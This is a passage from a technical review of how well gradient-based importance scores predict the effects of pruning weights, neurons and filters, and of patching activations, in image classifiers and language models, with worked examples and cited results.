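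Some language models also use the same matrix to turn input tokens into activations and to turn the last activations into predictions. *DPFormer* (2023) shows that the squared length of this matrix's gradient is the sum of the squared lengths from each use, plus twice the dot product of the two gradients. If a weight has a gradient of 3 from one use and −3 from the other, the square of its total gradient is 0, but adding the separate squares gives 18. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) traces the error to the assumption that each layer's contribution can be computed separately and then added.

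For per-weight scores in a language model, the simple remedy is to run one passage at a time and take the absolute value or the square after each one. This should be only slightly slower on long passages, because a thousand tokens already fill a large matrix. Another way is to multiply each passage's loss by one of the random signs described earlier before summing the batch, which works however often the model reuses a weight.

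### Scores for neurons and filters

Deleting scattered weights sets them to zero but leaves the matrix the same size, so ordinary hardware processes it no faster. Deleting a whole neuron, or a whole filter in an image classifier, makes the matrix smaller, but requires a single score for all the weights in that group.

The gate that SNIP puts on a single weight also works for a neuron. A neuron with incoming weights wⱼ computes z = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ. Multiply z by a gate c, which is 1 in the unchanged network. The slope of f with respect to c is d·z, where d is the backward signal at the neuron. Since the gradient of wⱼ is gⱼ = d·aⱼ,

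∂f/∂c = d Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼ(d·aⱼ) = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ

The slope of the gate is therefore the sum of weight times gradient over the neuron's incoming weights, plus the bias times its gradient if the neuron has a bias. With ReLU, a gate on the neuron's output has the same slope, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c.

In the earlier backward-pass example, one neuron had input activations of 2, 0 and 1 and a backward signal of 3, so its weights had gradients of 6, 0 and 3. Suppose the weights are 1, 4 and −1. Then z = 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the slope of the gate is 3 · 1 = 3. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the results gives 1 · 6 + 4 · 0 + (−1) · 3 = 3, which equals the slope of the gate.

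To get a score without a sign, we can square this sum, which gives 9, or square each product and then add, which gives 36 + 0 + 9 = 45. Summing before squaring is the proper first-order estimate because deleting the neuron removes all its weights together, so the −3 offsets part of the 6. Squaring before summing ignores this offset.

Summing before squaring is better in theory but can fail in practice. Molchanov and colleagues found that it had a very low correlation with the true effect of removal when the group was large. They attribute this to the gradients, which average close to zero once training has converged. The many small positive and negative terms in a large group's sum then nearly cancel. Because squares can't cancel, Molchanov and colleagues square each term before summing when they work directly on a filter's weights.

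Batch normalisation is an even clearer case. Multiplying all of a filter's weights by 1.01 doesn't change the network's output, because the normalisation divides the result by 1.01 again. The sum of weight times gradient over the filter must therefore be zero for the batch, even if the network can't work without the filter. Molchanov and colleagues compared gates placed before and after the normalisation in ResNet-18. The table gives the correlation between each ranking of the filters and the ranking by measured effect, where 1 means the same order.

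| Position of the gate | Average over the batch, then square | Square for each image, then add |
|---|---|---|
| After the normalisation | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Before the normalisation | 0.295 | 0.900 |

When the gate is placed before the normalisation, the slopes for individual images are nonzero but sum to zero, so squaring them before adding them up recovers most of the ranking. When the gate is placed after the normalisation, it acts only on the scale and shift that the normalisation layer learns for each filter, and little cancels.

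Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, built 396 group scores by combining the choices at each step, and used them to prune five image classifiers. Ranking groups by the sum of their signed scores did badly, and they advise against it. Every rule that removed the sign, before or after adding, was usable. Sums of squares did slightly better than the rest on average, but the best score was different for every network. For AlexNet it was the sum of squared products of weight and gradient, which removed 90.8% of the weights in the filters for a loss of at most one point of accuracy, compared with 85.9% for the best score based on weights alone.

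Group size also matters, because a sum tends to favour groups with many weights. Dividing by the number of weights corrects for this. It also helps with pruning, because the larger of two equally important filters is removed first. But an average can hide a single critical weight. If one weight in a group of 4,096 has a score of 100 and the others have 0, the average is about 0.02, lower than in a group where every weight scores 0.05. The largest score in each group is more useful for finding something like a super weight.

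### One ranking for the network or one per layer

Suppose one layer has weights with scores of 10, 9, 8 and 7, another has weights with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half the weights must be removed. A global cut-off keeps all of the first layer and none of the second, while a per-layer cut-off keeps the two highest-scoring weights in each.

Per-layer cut-offs need a fraction for each layer, and using the same fraction everywhere assumes that every layer has the same share of dispensable weights, which is rarely true. Frankle and colleagues compared several pruning methods and found that all of them except random deletion kept a larger share of the output layer than of other layers. The output layer has few weights, and they act directly on the output. Tanaka and colleagues report that global cut-offs worked far better than per-layer ones in earlier research, partly because they let the fraction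 vary between layers.

A global cut-off works only if scores are comparable across layers. Gradients generally aren't, because rescaling a neuron can move gradient from one layer to another without changing the function. The product of weight and gradient is safer. In ResNet-101, a larger classifier, Molchanov and colleagues' gate score correlated with measured effects at 0.87 within a layer, on average, and 0.97 across all layers. For weight size, the correlation fell from 0.65 within a layer to 0.59 across layers.

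McCoy, Wu and Butzin-Dozier (2025), in *AI Progress Should Be Measured by Capability-Per-Resource, Not Scale Alone*, nevertheless defend ranking by gradient. They want developers to publish a "gradient blueprint" with each language model, a file that lists the size of the gradient in every part of the network, so that others can fine-tune only the parts with the largest gradients. Their position paper has no experiments, and its main example, a model adapted to biomedical text, is hypothetical. Their ideal measure multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is much too large to invert. To avoid inverting it, they assume that the matrix has no entries linking different blocks of weights, such as layers, and that within block i it scales every gradient by the same factor, cᵢ. A ranking by gradient should then nearly match a ranking by the ideal measure.

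Within a block this follows, because a common factor doesn't change the order. Between blocks, the factors would also have to be about equal, and neither assumption makes them so. The factor is roughly one divided by the block's Fisher information. If each weight of the three-weight network is its own block, the numbers are:

| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Fisher information | 36 | 1 | 4 |
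| Factor cᵢ | 0.028 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Factor times gradient | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |

The ideal measure ranks the weights in the opposite order to the gradient. This is an extreme case, because with one input and one output the Fisher information is the squared gradient. The disagreement should be smaller for blocks of many weights averaged over many inputs, but the factors can still be arbitrary. Multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 changes c₁ from 0.028 to 2.8 and c₂ from 1 to 0.01, although the network computes the same function.

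Uniform scaling within a block is doubtful too. In the small layer above, the squared gradients of six weights range from 0 to 36 on a single input. McCoy and colleagues also assume that the r-th largest gradient is proportional to r^(−α). In their example, α = 1.5, which makes the thousandth-largest gradient about 32,000 times smaller than the largest, and its square about a billion times smaller. Since the Fisher information is an average of squared gradients, it is probably not uniform in any block that contains both. The blueprint would be more useful if it included weight times gradient alongside the gradient, or ranked the weights separately inside each block.

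### Layer collapse

Even when a score measures the same thing in every layer, a global cut-off at high compression can remove a whole layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed instead. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse, and it makes accuracy fall abruptly to chance. It can happen with SNIP's score, for example.

The layer that disappears depends on the method. Random deletion removes about the same fraction of every layer, so the smallest layer runs out first. Ranking an untrained network's weights by size empties the widest layers, because standard starting weights are smaller there. Gradient methods such as SNIP and GraSP empty the layer with the most weights, because all layers have about the same total score and the largest layer therefore has the lowest average score per weight.

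A network with N weights in L layers can in principle shrink by a factor of N/L, to one weight per layer, before it collapses. Tanaka and colleagues propose that any good method should reach this limit. Their method, SynFlow, reaches it by pruning in many small steps and recomputing the scores after each one. Suppose a layer of 1,000 weights and a layer of 10 weights both have a total score of 100, so their average scores are 0.1 and 10. Keeping only the top 10 weights in one step deletes the large layer entirely. With many steps, the large layer loses weights first, but the two layers' totals stay equal, so the large layer's average score rises as it shrinks. Once it has 10 weights left, its average score matches the small layer's, and pruning starts to remove weights from both.

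SynFlow uses no data. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in all ones, adds up the outputs, and scores each weight by its value times its gradient. For a simple ReLU network, this gives the same sum over routes as the score of Gonon and colleagues. The absolute values keep every score positive, which the proof requires.

Recomputing the scores between pruning steps can cause whole neurons to be removed. Once a neuron loses an outgoing weight, its incoming weights lie on fewer routes and score lower in the next step, so they are likely to be removed too. Frankle and colleagues called this neuron collapse and found that SynFlow removed 52% of the neurons in the classifier VGG-16, while SNIP removed 11%.

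### Shuffling the selected weights

Frankle and colleagues also tested whether a method's choice of individual weights within each layer matters. They scored the weights of an untrained network, marked the ones to delete, and then shuffled the marks at random within each layer. Each layer still lost the same number of weights, but those weights were chosen at random. Then they trained the remaining network. They did this for SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and weight size, on four image classifiers.

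Shuffling never lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. With SynFlow, it helped in two of the networks when very few weights remained, because it spread the deletions over more neurons. Drawing new random starting values for the surviving weights made no difference. The scores were therefore useful only for setting how many weights to delete from each layer. Accuracy seems fairly insensitive even to those numbers. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP more than 60%, yet the best and worst methods were less than one point apart in accuracy.

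*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) looked for the cause in the weights that survive pruning. Under all four methods, shuffling or redrawing barely changed the distribution of these weights within each layer. This makes sense for a network with random weights, where one position in a layer is much like another. An exception would be a first layer whose weights are tied to particular pixels, like the one in which SNIP dropped connections from blank parts of the image. When Frankle and colleagues tested such a network, shuffling SNIP's selection lowered accuracy only when few weights remained.

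Which weights are removed matters more in trained networks. After training, ResNet-20 can lose the smallest 73.8% of its weights and still match the full network's accuracy. When Frankle and colleagues shuffled which weights were removed, that limit fell to 49%. With SNIP's score, which was designed for untrained networks, shuffling after training reduced accuracy slightly on ResNet-20, hardly at all on VGG-16, and noticeably more on ResNet-18.

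A set of weights selected by a gradient score, including for fine-tuning, should beat a random set with the same number of weights in each layer. Selecting the largest weights of OLMo-1B failed a similar test.

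## How well gradient scores predict the effect of a single change

To check a gradient score, researchers make the corresponding change, rerun the network and compare the measured effect, which they call the oracle, with the prediction. Testing one change at a time keeps interactions between weights out of the comparison, so any error comes from the size of the change and how the network responds to it.

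### Curves and corners

The function tanh, which some networks use in place of ReLU, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose a network's output is tanh(w), with w = 2. The output is 0.96 and the slope is 0.07, so the first-order estimate for deleting w is −2 · 0.07 = −0.14. Deleting w actually takes the output to tanh(0) = 0, a change of −0.96. This is almost seven times the estimate because the curve has saturated, or nearly levelled off, at w = 2.

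The estimate is reasonable for small changes. Lowering w by 0.1 changes the output by −0.0078, and the estimate is −0.0071. The estimate is inaccurate for deletion because deletion moves w through the steep part of the curve, and the slope at 2 gives almost no information about that part.

Adding the second-order term of the Taylor series, ½hδ², improves the estimate somewhat. The second derivative h at w = 2 is −0.14 and δ is −2, so the term is −0.27 and the new estimate is −0.41. The third-order term improves it further, to −0.75, but all of these terms use only derivatives at w = 2.

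A ReLU that is off is a harder case because higher-order terms don't help. If w1 in the three-weight network is −0.1 instead of 0.5, the ReLU's input at x = 2 is −0.2 and its output is 0. The gradients of w1 and w2 are then 0, and so are all the higher derivatives. But raising w1 to 0.5 turns the ReLU on and changes f by 3. A score of 0 is correct for a tiny nudge and for deleting w1 or w2, since neither changes the output. It is wrong only for a change that makes the ReLU's input positive.

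### Averaging the gradient along the path

The first-order formula becomes exact if it multiplies the change in the weight by the average slope over all the values the weight passes through, instead of the slope at its starting value. For tanh, the average slope between 2 and 0 is 0.482, and −2 · 0.482 = −0.96, the true effect. In the ReLU example, w1 goes from −0.1 to 0.5. The slope is 0 for the first sixth of that range and 6 for the rest, so it averages 5, and 5 · 0.6 = 3.

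A few points along the path are often enough. The slopes of tanh at 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.18 and 0.79, and using their average gives an estimate of −0.97. Using only the slope at the halfway point, w = 1, gives −0.84.

Path averaging doesn't save any computation for single weights. Each point on the path is a network with a different value of one weight, so every weight needs its own forward and backward passes. Deleting a weight takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect of removing it. Path averaging is more useful for explaining why a gradient is misleading, or for scoring groups of weights without relying on the gradient at a single point.

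In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to whole neurons in image classifiers. They shrank a neuron's weights by a few percent at a time, multiplied the size of the weights by the size of the gradient at each step, and added up the products. For some neurons in ResNet-56, the gradient rose considerably as the weights shrank towards zero, so a small gradient at the start was a bad reason to remove them. The table gives the network's accuracy on a set of small photographs in ten categories after neurons were removed without retraining. The full network's accuracy was 93.5%.

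| Score | 75% of weights removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 42.4% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Gradient | 77.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Weight size times gradient | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| Gradient, added up along the path | 93.0% | 91.9% | 77.2% |
| Weight size times gradient, added up along the path | 93.2% | 92.8% | 85.4% |

At 90%, only the two path scores did better than guessing. This is indirect evidence about single changes, because the experiment removes many neurons and recomputes the scores as it goes. The score also differs from the exact integral because it adds up sizes without signs. A gradient that is +3 for half the path and −3 for the other half gives a high score, although the true change is zero.

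### Optimal Brain Damage

The gradient of the average loss is close to zero in a trained network, so a first-order estimate based on it predicts that deleting almost any weight changes nothing. In Optimal Brain Damage, Le Cun and colleagues therefore drop the gradient term and keep the curvature. The predicted rise in the loss from deleting weight i is

½hᵢᵢθᵢ²

where hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is close to quadratic. It also assumes that the effects of several deletions simply add up, which leaves out the off-diagonal curvature.

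The three-weight network shows what each of the two terms contributes. Suppose again that the correct output is 0.9 but the network outputs 1, so the squared error is 0.01.

| Change in loss on deletion | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient term only | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Curvature term only (Optimal Brain Damage) | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Both terms | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Measured | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

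The gradient term has the wrong sign for w1 and w2. The curvature term is slightly off because the loss isn't quite at its minimum, but it ranks the weights correctly. Using both terms makes the prediction exact, since the squared error is quadratic as long as the ReLU stays on. If the correct output were 1, the gradient would be zero and the curvature term alone would be exact.

With squared error, the curvature is roughly twice the squared slope of the output, provided the output is nearly linear in the weight. The score is then the squared product of the weight and the output's gradient, which for w1 is 3² = 9. Le Cun and colleagues mention this kind of simplification because it guarantees a positive curvature. On a single input with a single output, Optimal Brain Damage with this simplification ranks weights in the same order as the weight-times-gradient score for the output. So whether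 a score is first-order or second-order matters less than whether it uses derivatives of the output or of the loss.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on their digit-recognition network by deleting weights in order of score and comparing the actual error with the sum of the scores. The two agreed well for about the first 800 weights, or 30% of the total, then diverged. This was partly because of interactions between weights and partly because the later deletions involved larger weights, for which the quadratic approximation is worse. Deleting weights in order of size raised the error much faster, and random deletion raised it too much to show on the same plot. With retraining after deletion, the network could lose about 1,500 weights with almost no change in error on the training or test images.

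The researchers also used the method to redesign an older network with 10,000 weights. Charts of the scores showed that large groups of weights were expendable, and removing the second-to-last layer halved the network. The squared error on the test images rose by 50%, but the share of misread digits fell. Even an accurate prediction of the loss can therefore be a poor guide to the result the user cares about, such as the error rate.

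*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) used the off-diagonal terms of the Hessian as well and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

### Deleting filters one at a time

The best-known oracle test for image classifiers is by Molchanov and colleagues, who set each filter of a network to zero in turn and measured the squared change in loss on a few thousand ImageNet photographs. They then compared this ranking of the filters with the rankings from several scores. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the measured ranking across all the tested layers.

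| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared slope of a gate after batch normalisation | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Squared weight times gradient, summed over the filter | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| First-order score computed on a layer's outputs | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Scale learned by batch normalisation | 0.807 | 0.257 | 0.597 |
| Weight size | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

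The gate score, the group score built from weight times gradient, had a correlation above 0.93 in all three networks. The sum over the filter's weights stayed above 0.8, and every other score did badly in at least one network. Within a single layer, the gate score's average correlation was lower, at 0.87, 0.97 and 0.85, so part of its agreement across the whole network comes from predicting the differences between layers.

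A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the predicted values are accurate. On VGG11-BN, the predicted order was almost perfect, but the ordinary correlation between predicted and measured values was only 0.80. It was above 0.92 for the other two networks, and Molchanov and colleagues conclude that they can almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron. That conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation ignores any constant factor between prediction and measurement, and a few very important filters can largely determine it when the effects are squared.

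A first-order score works well on the loss of a trained network, even though the average gradient is close to zero, probably because Molchanov and colleagues square the gradient of each batch before averaging. They show that the score then measures the variance of the gradient, which they identify with the Fisher information. Near a good minimum, the Fisher information approximates the curvature, so the score may work for much the same reason as Optimal Brain Damage, though it uses no second derivatives. This would also explain why adding a real second-order term on ResNet-18 raised the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.96.

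Gradient scores are more accurate in some parts of a network than in others. In ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.96 for the first filter layer of each block and 0.81 for the second. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites earlier work that found first-order scores inaccurate in some layers, especially deep ones, where removing a unit with a low score can still raise the loss.

### Replacing activations in language models

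Most tests on language models change activations instead of weights. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one activation with its value on another prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the change in the output. The two prompts might be "Barcelona is in" and "Beijing is in", and the output might be the probability of "Spain". If replacing one neuron's output lowers that probability, the neuron helps produce the answer.

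Each replacement takes a separate forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. If an activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, the estimate is

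change in f ≈ (a′ − a) · slope of f with respect to a

This is the same first-order approximation as for weights, with δ = a′ − a instead of δ = −θ. The Taylor series applies to any number the output depends on, and the backward pass already computes the slopes for activations to get the slopes for weights.

A weight W that multiplies an input activation a adds W·a to the input of a neuron at every token, and deleting the weight removes all these contributions. The weight-times-gradient score is therefore exactly the attribution-patching estimate for setting the contributions to zero, summed over the tokens. If patching estimates fail because the model is nonlinear downstream of a neuron, estimates for the neuron's weights can fail for the same reason.

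Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of patching edges (connections from one component to a later one) in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). For the worst outliers, Syed et al. moved the activation gradually from one value to the other. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change.

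The line that best fits their data has a slope of 0.531, which they take as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be, but this is weak evidence. The slope of a best-fit line is the correlation times the ratio between the spreads of the two quantities. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the spreads must be about equal, and the low slope comes almost entirely from scatter. The slope does imply that the largest estimates are too large on average, as the largest of any set of noisy estimates tend to be.

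Even so, the estimates were good at finding circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task. Syed and colleagues ranked the edges by estimated effect and compared the top ones with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Averaged over three tasks, this ranking recovered the circuits better than a method based on real patching. Finding a circuit is easier than estimating each effect accurately, because the important edges only need to score higher than the rest. The paper also acknowledges that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

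Other tests found much better agreement. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports an experiment that scaled down the activations of one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. For the tokens and layers with the largest effects, the median measured effect was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares first-order estimates with the measured effect of patching a model's whole internal state. The median error ranged from 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

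The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which, as in the tanh example, passes its final logits through a scaled tanh to stop them from growing too large. In 47 of its 71 tasks, a measured maximum was higher than the linear theory predicted. Removing the tanh reduced that number to zero.

Medians describe typical cases, but a researcher who screens a million components also needs to know about the important ones the estimate misses.

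### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such misses in Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion weights. Ranking a component too low is a bigger problem than ranking one too high, because a researcher can check the top of the list with real patching and discard the wrong entries, but a component wrongly ranked low never gets checked. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these misses.

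The first source of error is saturation in attention. Attention gives each earlier token a score and uses a softmax to convert the scores to weights that add up to 1. If two tokens have scores of 6 and 0, their attention weights are 0.998 and 0.002. The slope of the larger weight with respect to its score is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is that a patch lowering that score by 12 will lower the weight by 0.03, when it actually lowers it by 0.995.

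The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two extra forward passes. This fix accounted for most of the improvement for attention in the example the paper plots.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too strong, it comes to about −10, and the estimated total is about 0, so the component wrongly appears to have no effect.

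Kramár and colleagues deal with this cancellation by running the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect prevents the cancellation. The method needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many with some reuse of computation. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt usually don't on another.

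They also propose setting aside the components with the highest estimates, patching random subsets of the others, and using the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect that the method could have missed.

Saturated attention should affect the gradient scores of weights too. The query and key weights influence the output only through the softmax, so their gradients shrink when attention is saturated, even if deleting the weights would change the output a lot. This might be one reason He and colleagues found so few high-scoring weights in the query and key matrices.

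### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that correcting the gradient estimate with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function makes it worse, although that curvature is easy to calculate. Across three model families, the curvature of the final output with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). The corrected estimates had errors above 750%. Most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component.

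Their alternative uses the curvature of the whole network along the direction of the patch. If the patch changes a component's activations by a list of numbers δ, and H is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to those activations, the corrected estimate is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

This is the second-order Taylor estimate again, which can be computed without building H. One backward pass computes the gradient g, and a second differentiates the single number g · δ to give Hδ.

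From the same quantities, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

For deleting w = 2 in the tanh example, R is 0.27/0.14, or about 1.9. A value near 0 means the first-order estimate is probably fine, and a value near 1 means accounting for curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged components did too.

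When a patch is large, a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into K equal steps and correct each one. In the tanh example, one step gives −0.41, two give −0.88, and five give −0.96, the correct value to two decimal places. Their theory predicts that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The next table gives the average error on the five components, such as attention heads, with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, completing a sentence with a number larger than an earlier one, and recalling a fact.

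| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
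| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, the one-step version for attention heads reduces the error by a median of about 26% across fourteen pairs of model and task. Only one pair exceeds 72%, although they summarise the gain as 72 to 90%. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the error gets much worse. The five-step version is clearly better, and on the name task it removes most of the error in several models.

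Errors are largest on fact recall, and no correction reduces them much. Path averaging should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but with ten points it still leaves an error of 63.9% on Pythia-410M. Either the output changes too sharply along the path for ten points to capture, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

A more basic problem is that correcting the estimate for one component takes more computation than measuring its effect exactly. Zhang and Wang put the correction at about three times the work of a single backward pass. Each correction needs its own passes, whereas one backward pass gives the first-order estimates for every component. Rerunning the model with one component patched gives the exact effect in a single forward pass. Zhang and Wang compare their method mainly with path averaging, which is even slower.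 On models with 8 billion weights or more, path averaging would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, while the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours.

Calculating the reliability score first doesn't avoid this, because the correction is the score's numerator. The main value of the work is its diagnosis that the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component and that no fix at the component itself can remove it.

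### A few exact measurements

Four months later, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used the computation for real patching instead. Their method relies on patterns in the errors. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, the errors of many components also tend to have the same sign, so measuring the error on a few gives some information about the rest.

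In each layer, they measure the effects of 256 neurons by patching them. Some of these neurons are a small sample spread evenly over high and low estimates, and the rest are the neurons with the largest estimates. They then add the sample's median error to the estimate of every neuron they didn't measure. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

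The sample used to estimate the correction has to be representative. The neurons with the largest estimates have unusual errors, so applying their median error to the other neurons gave worse results than no correction in eight of nine settings.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On fact recall, a correction learned for each attention head from earlier prompts reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75 to 79%, without new measurements. On the name task, the same procedure raised the error for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 52%.

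### From activations back to single weights

Gradient scores should estimate the effect of deleting a typical weight better than the effect of patching an activation, mainly because deleting a weight is a smaller change. Patching replaces a neuron's entire output at a token. A single weight supplies one of thousands of terms in the neuron's input, so deleting it usually changes that input only slightly, and the network responds almost linearly to small changes. An R² of 0.27 for patched connections therefore doesn't mean that weight-times-gradient scores are equally poor.

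Weights also have two disadvantages. A weight acts before its neuron's activation function, so its effect passes through that function as well as everything downstream. Zhang and Wang's correction reduced the error by 56 to 67% for neurons patched before the activation function but by only 2 to 7% for neurons patched after it, because the first-order estimate was already nearly right there. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the function for the same reason. A weight also acts at every token, so changing one weight changes many activations, and these changes can interact.

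Gradient scores are most likely to mispredict the effect of deleting super weights, because deleting them is a very large change. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted the super weights of OLMo-7B, a larger version of OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, equivalent to guessing at random among about 42,000 tokens. Gradients from the intact model are unlikely to predict such a large increase, though they might still rank these weights near the top.

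*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a network's weight matrices into simpler pieces and estimates which pieces the network uses on each input. An earlier version of the method made these estimates with gradients. The new version uses a small trained predictor instead, and tests its predictions by deleting random fractions of the pieces it marks as unused. One reason the paper gives for the change is that gradient estimates are often poor approximations of true importance, but the work it cites for this, by Syed and colleagues, measured activations, not weights.

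In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once, deleted each weight in turn, and recorded how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule, they kept the quarter of the weights in every matrix with the largest effects and deleted the rest. The remaining network still did well on that rule but worse on the others. They then repeated the procedure using a first-order estimate of the squared output change instead of the measured effects, and again got networks that specialised in the chosen rule.

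This suggests that the first-order estimate is good enough to separate important weights from unimportant ones in a small network. But a score can rank many weights in the wrong order and still pick a useful quarter of each matrix, so the result doesn't show whether the score would find the ten most important weights.

For a large model, a researcher could check the scores by deleting a sample of weights one at a time. A sample of 1,000 weights takes 1,000 forward passes per input, which is practical even for a model with billions of weights. The sample should include weights with high, middling and low scores, because a random sample would contain almost none of the weights that matter and the comparison would mostly measure numerical noise.

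The random signs that estimate column norms can also estimate the curvature of every weight in one go. Let z be a list with a random sign for each weight, and multiply each entry of Hz by the matching sign:

zᵢ(Hz)ᵢ = hᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

The sum again averages to zero, which leaves only the curvature of weight i. Computing Hz takes two backward passes, however many weights there are. Zhang and colleagues used this estimator to choose which attention heads to measure. On fact recall with 128 measurements per prompt, it reduced the error by 31 to 35% compared with measuring the heads with the largest estimates. With only 16 measurements, it did worse than that method. For single weights, the noise could be a much bigger problem, since each weight's estimate includes its interactions with every other weight.

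## What happens when many weights change at once

A gradient score estimates the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. But people use these scores to choose thousands or millions of weights to delete or retrain together. In the three-weight network at x = 2, deleting w1 changes f by −3, and so does deleting w2. Adding the two scores predicts a change of −6 for deleting both, but f goes from 1 to −2, a change of only −3.

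The second-order terms of the Taylor series account for the difference. The slope of f with respect to w1 is w2·x, so it changes by x = 2 for each unit of change in w2. Deletion changes w1 by −0.5 and w2 by −3, and the cross term is

h₁₂δ₁δ₂ = 2 · (−0.5) · (−3) = +3

The factor of ½ drops out because the double sum counts each pair of weights twice. The corrected prediction is −6 + 3 = −3, which is exact because f is linear in each of the two weights.

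The sum is wrong because w1 and w2 lie on the same route. The route contributes 3 to the output only if both weights are present, so each weight's score includes the full 3. This double counting gets worse with depth. In a simple ReLU network without biases or shortcuts, the signed scores in each layer add up to the output f. Adding the scores of all the weights in a 50-layer network therefore predicts that deleting them all will change the output by −50f, when the true change is −f.

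Interactions between weights can matter even when each one is tiny, because there are so many pairs. Suppose deleting any one of 1,000 weights raises the loss by 0.001, and each pair has an interaction of size 0.000004, or 0.4% of a single effect. The single effects add up to 1. The 499,500 interactions add up to about 2 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.003 if their signs are random. Testing the weights one at a time can't show which case applies.

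### Backups

Interactions can also make a sum of scores far too small. Consider a network with two weights and the output

f = min(1, u1 + u2)

which a ReLU network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − u1 − u2). If u1 = u2 = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Changing either weight slightly has no effect, so both gradients are 0. Deleting either weight leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1. Deleting both reduces it to 0, a change of −1.

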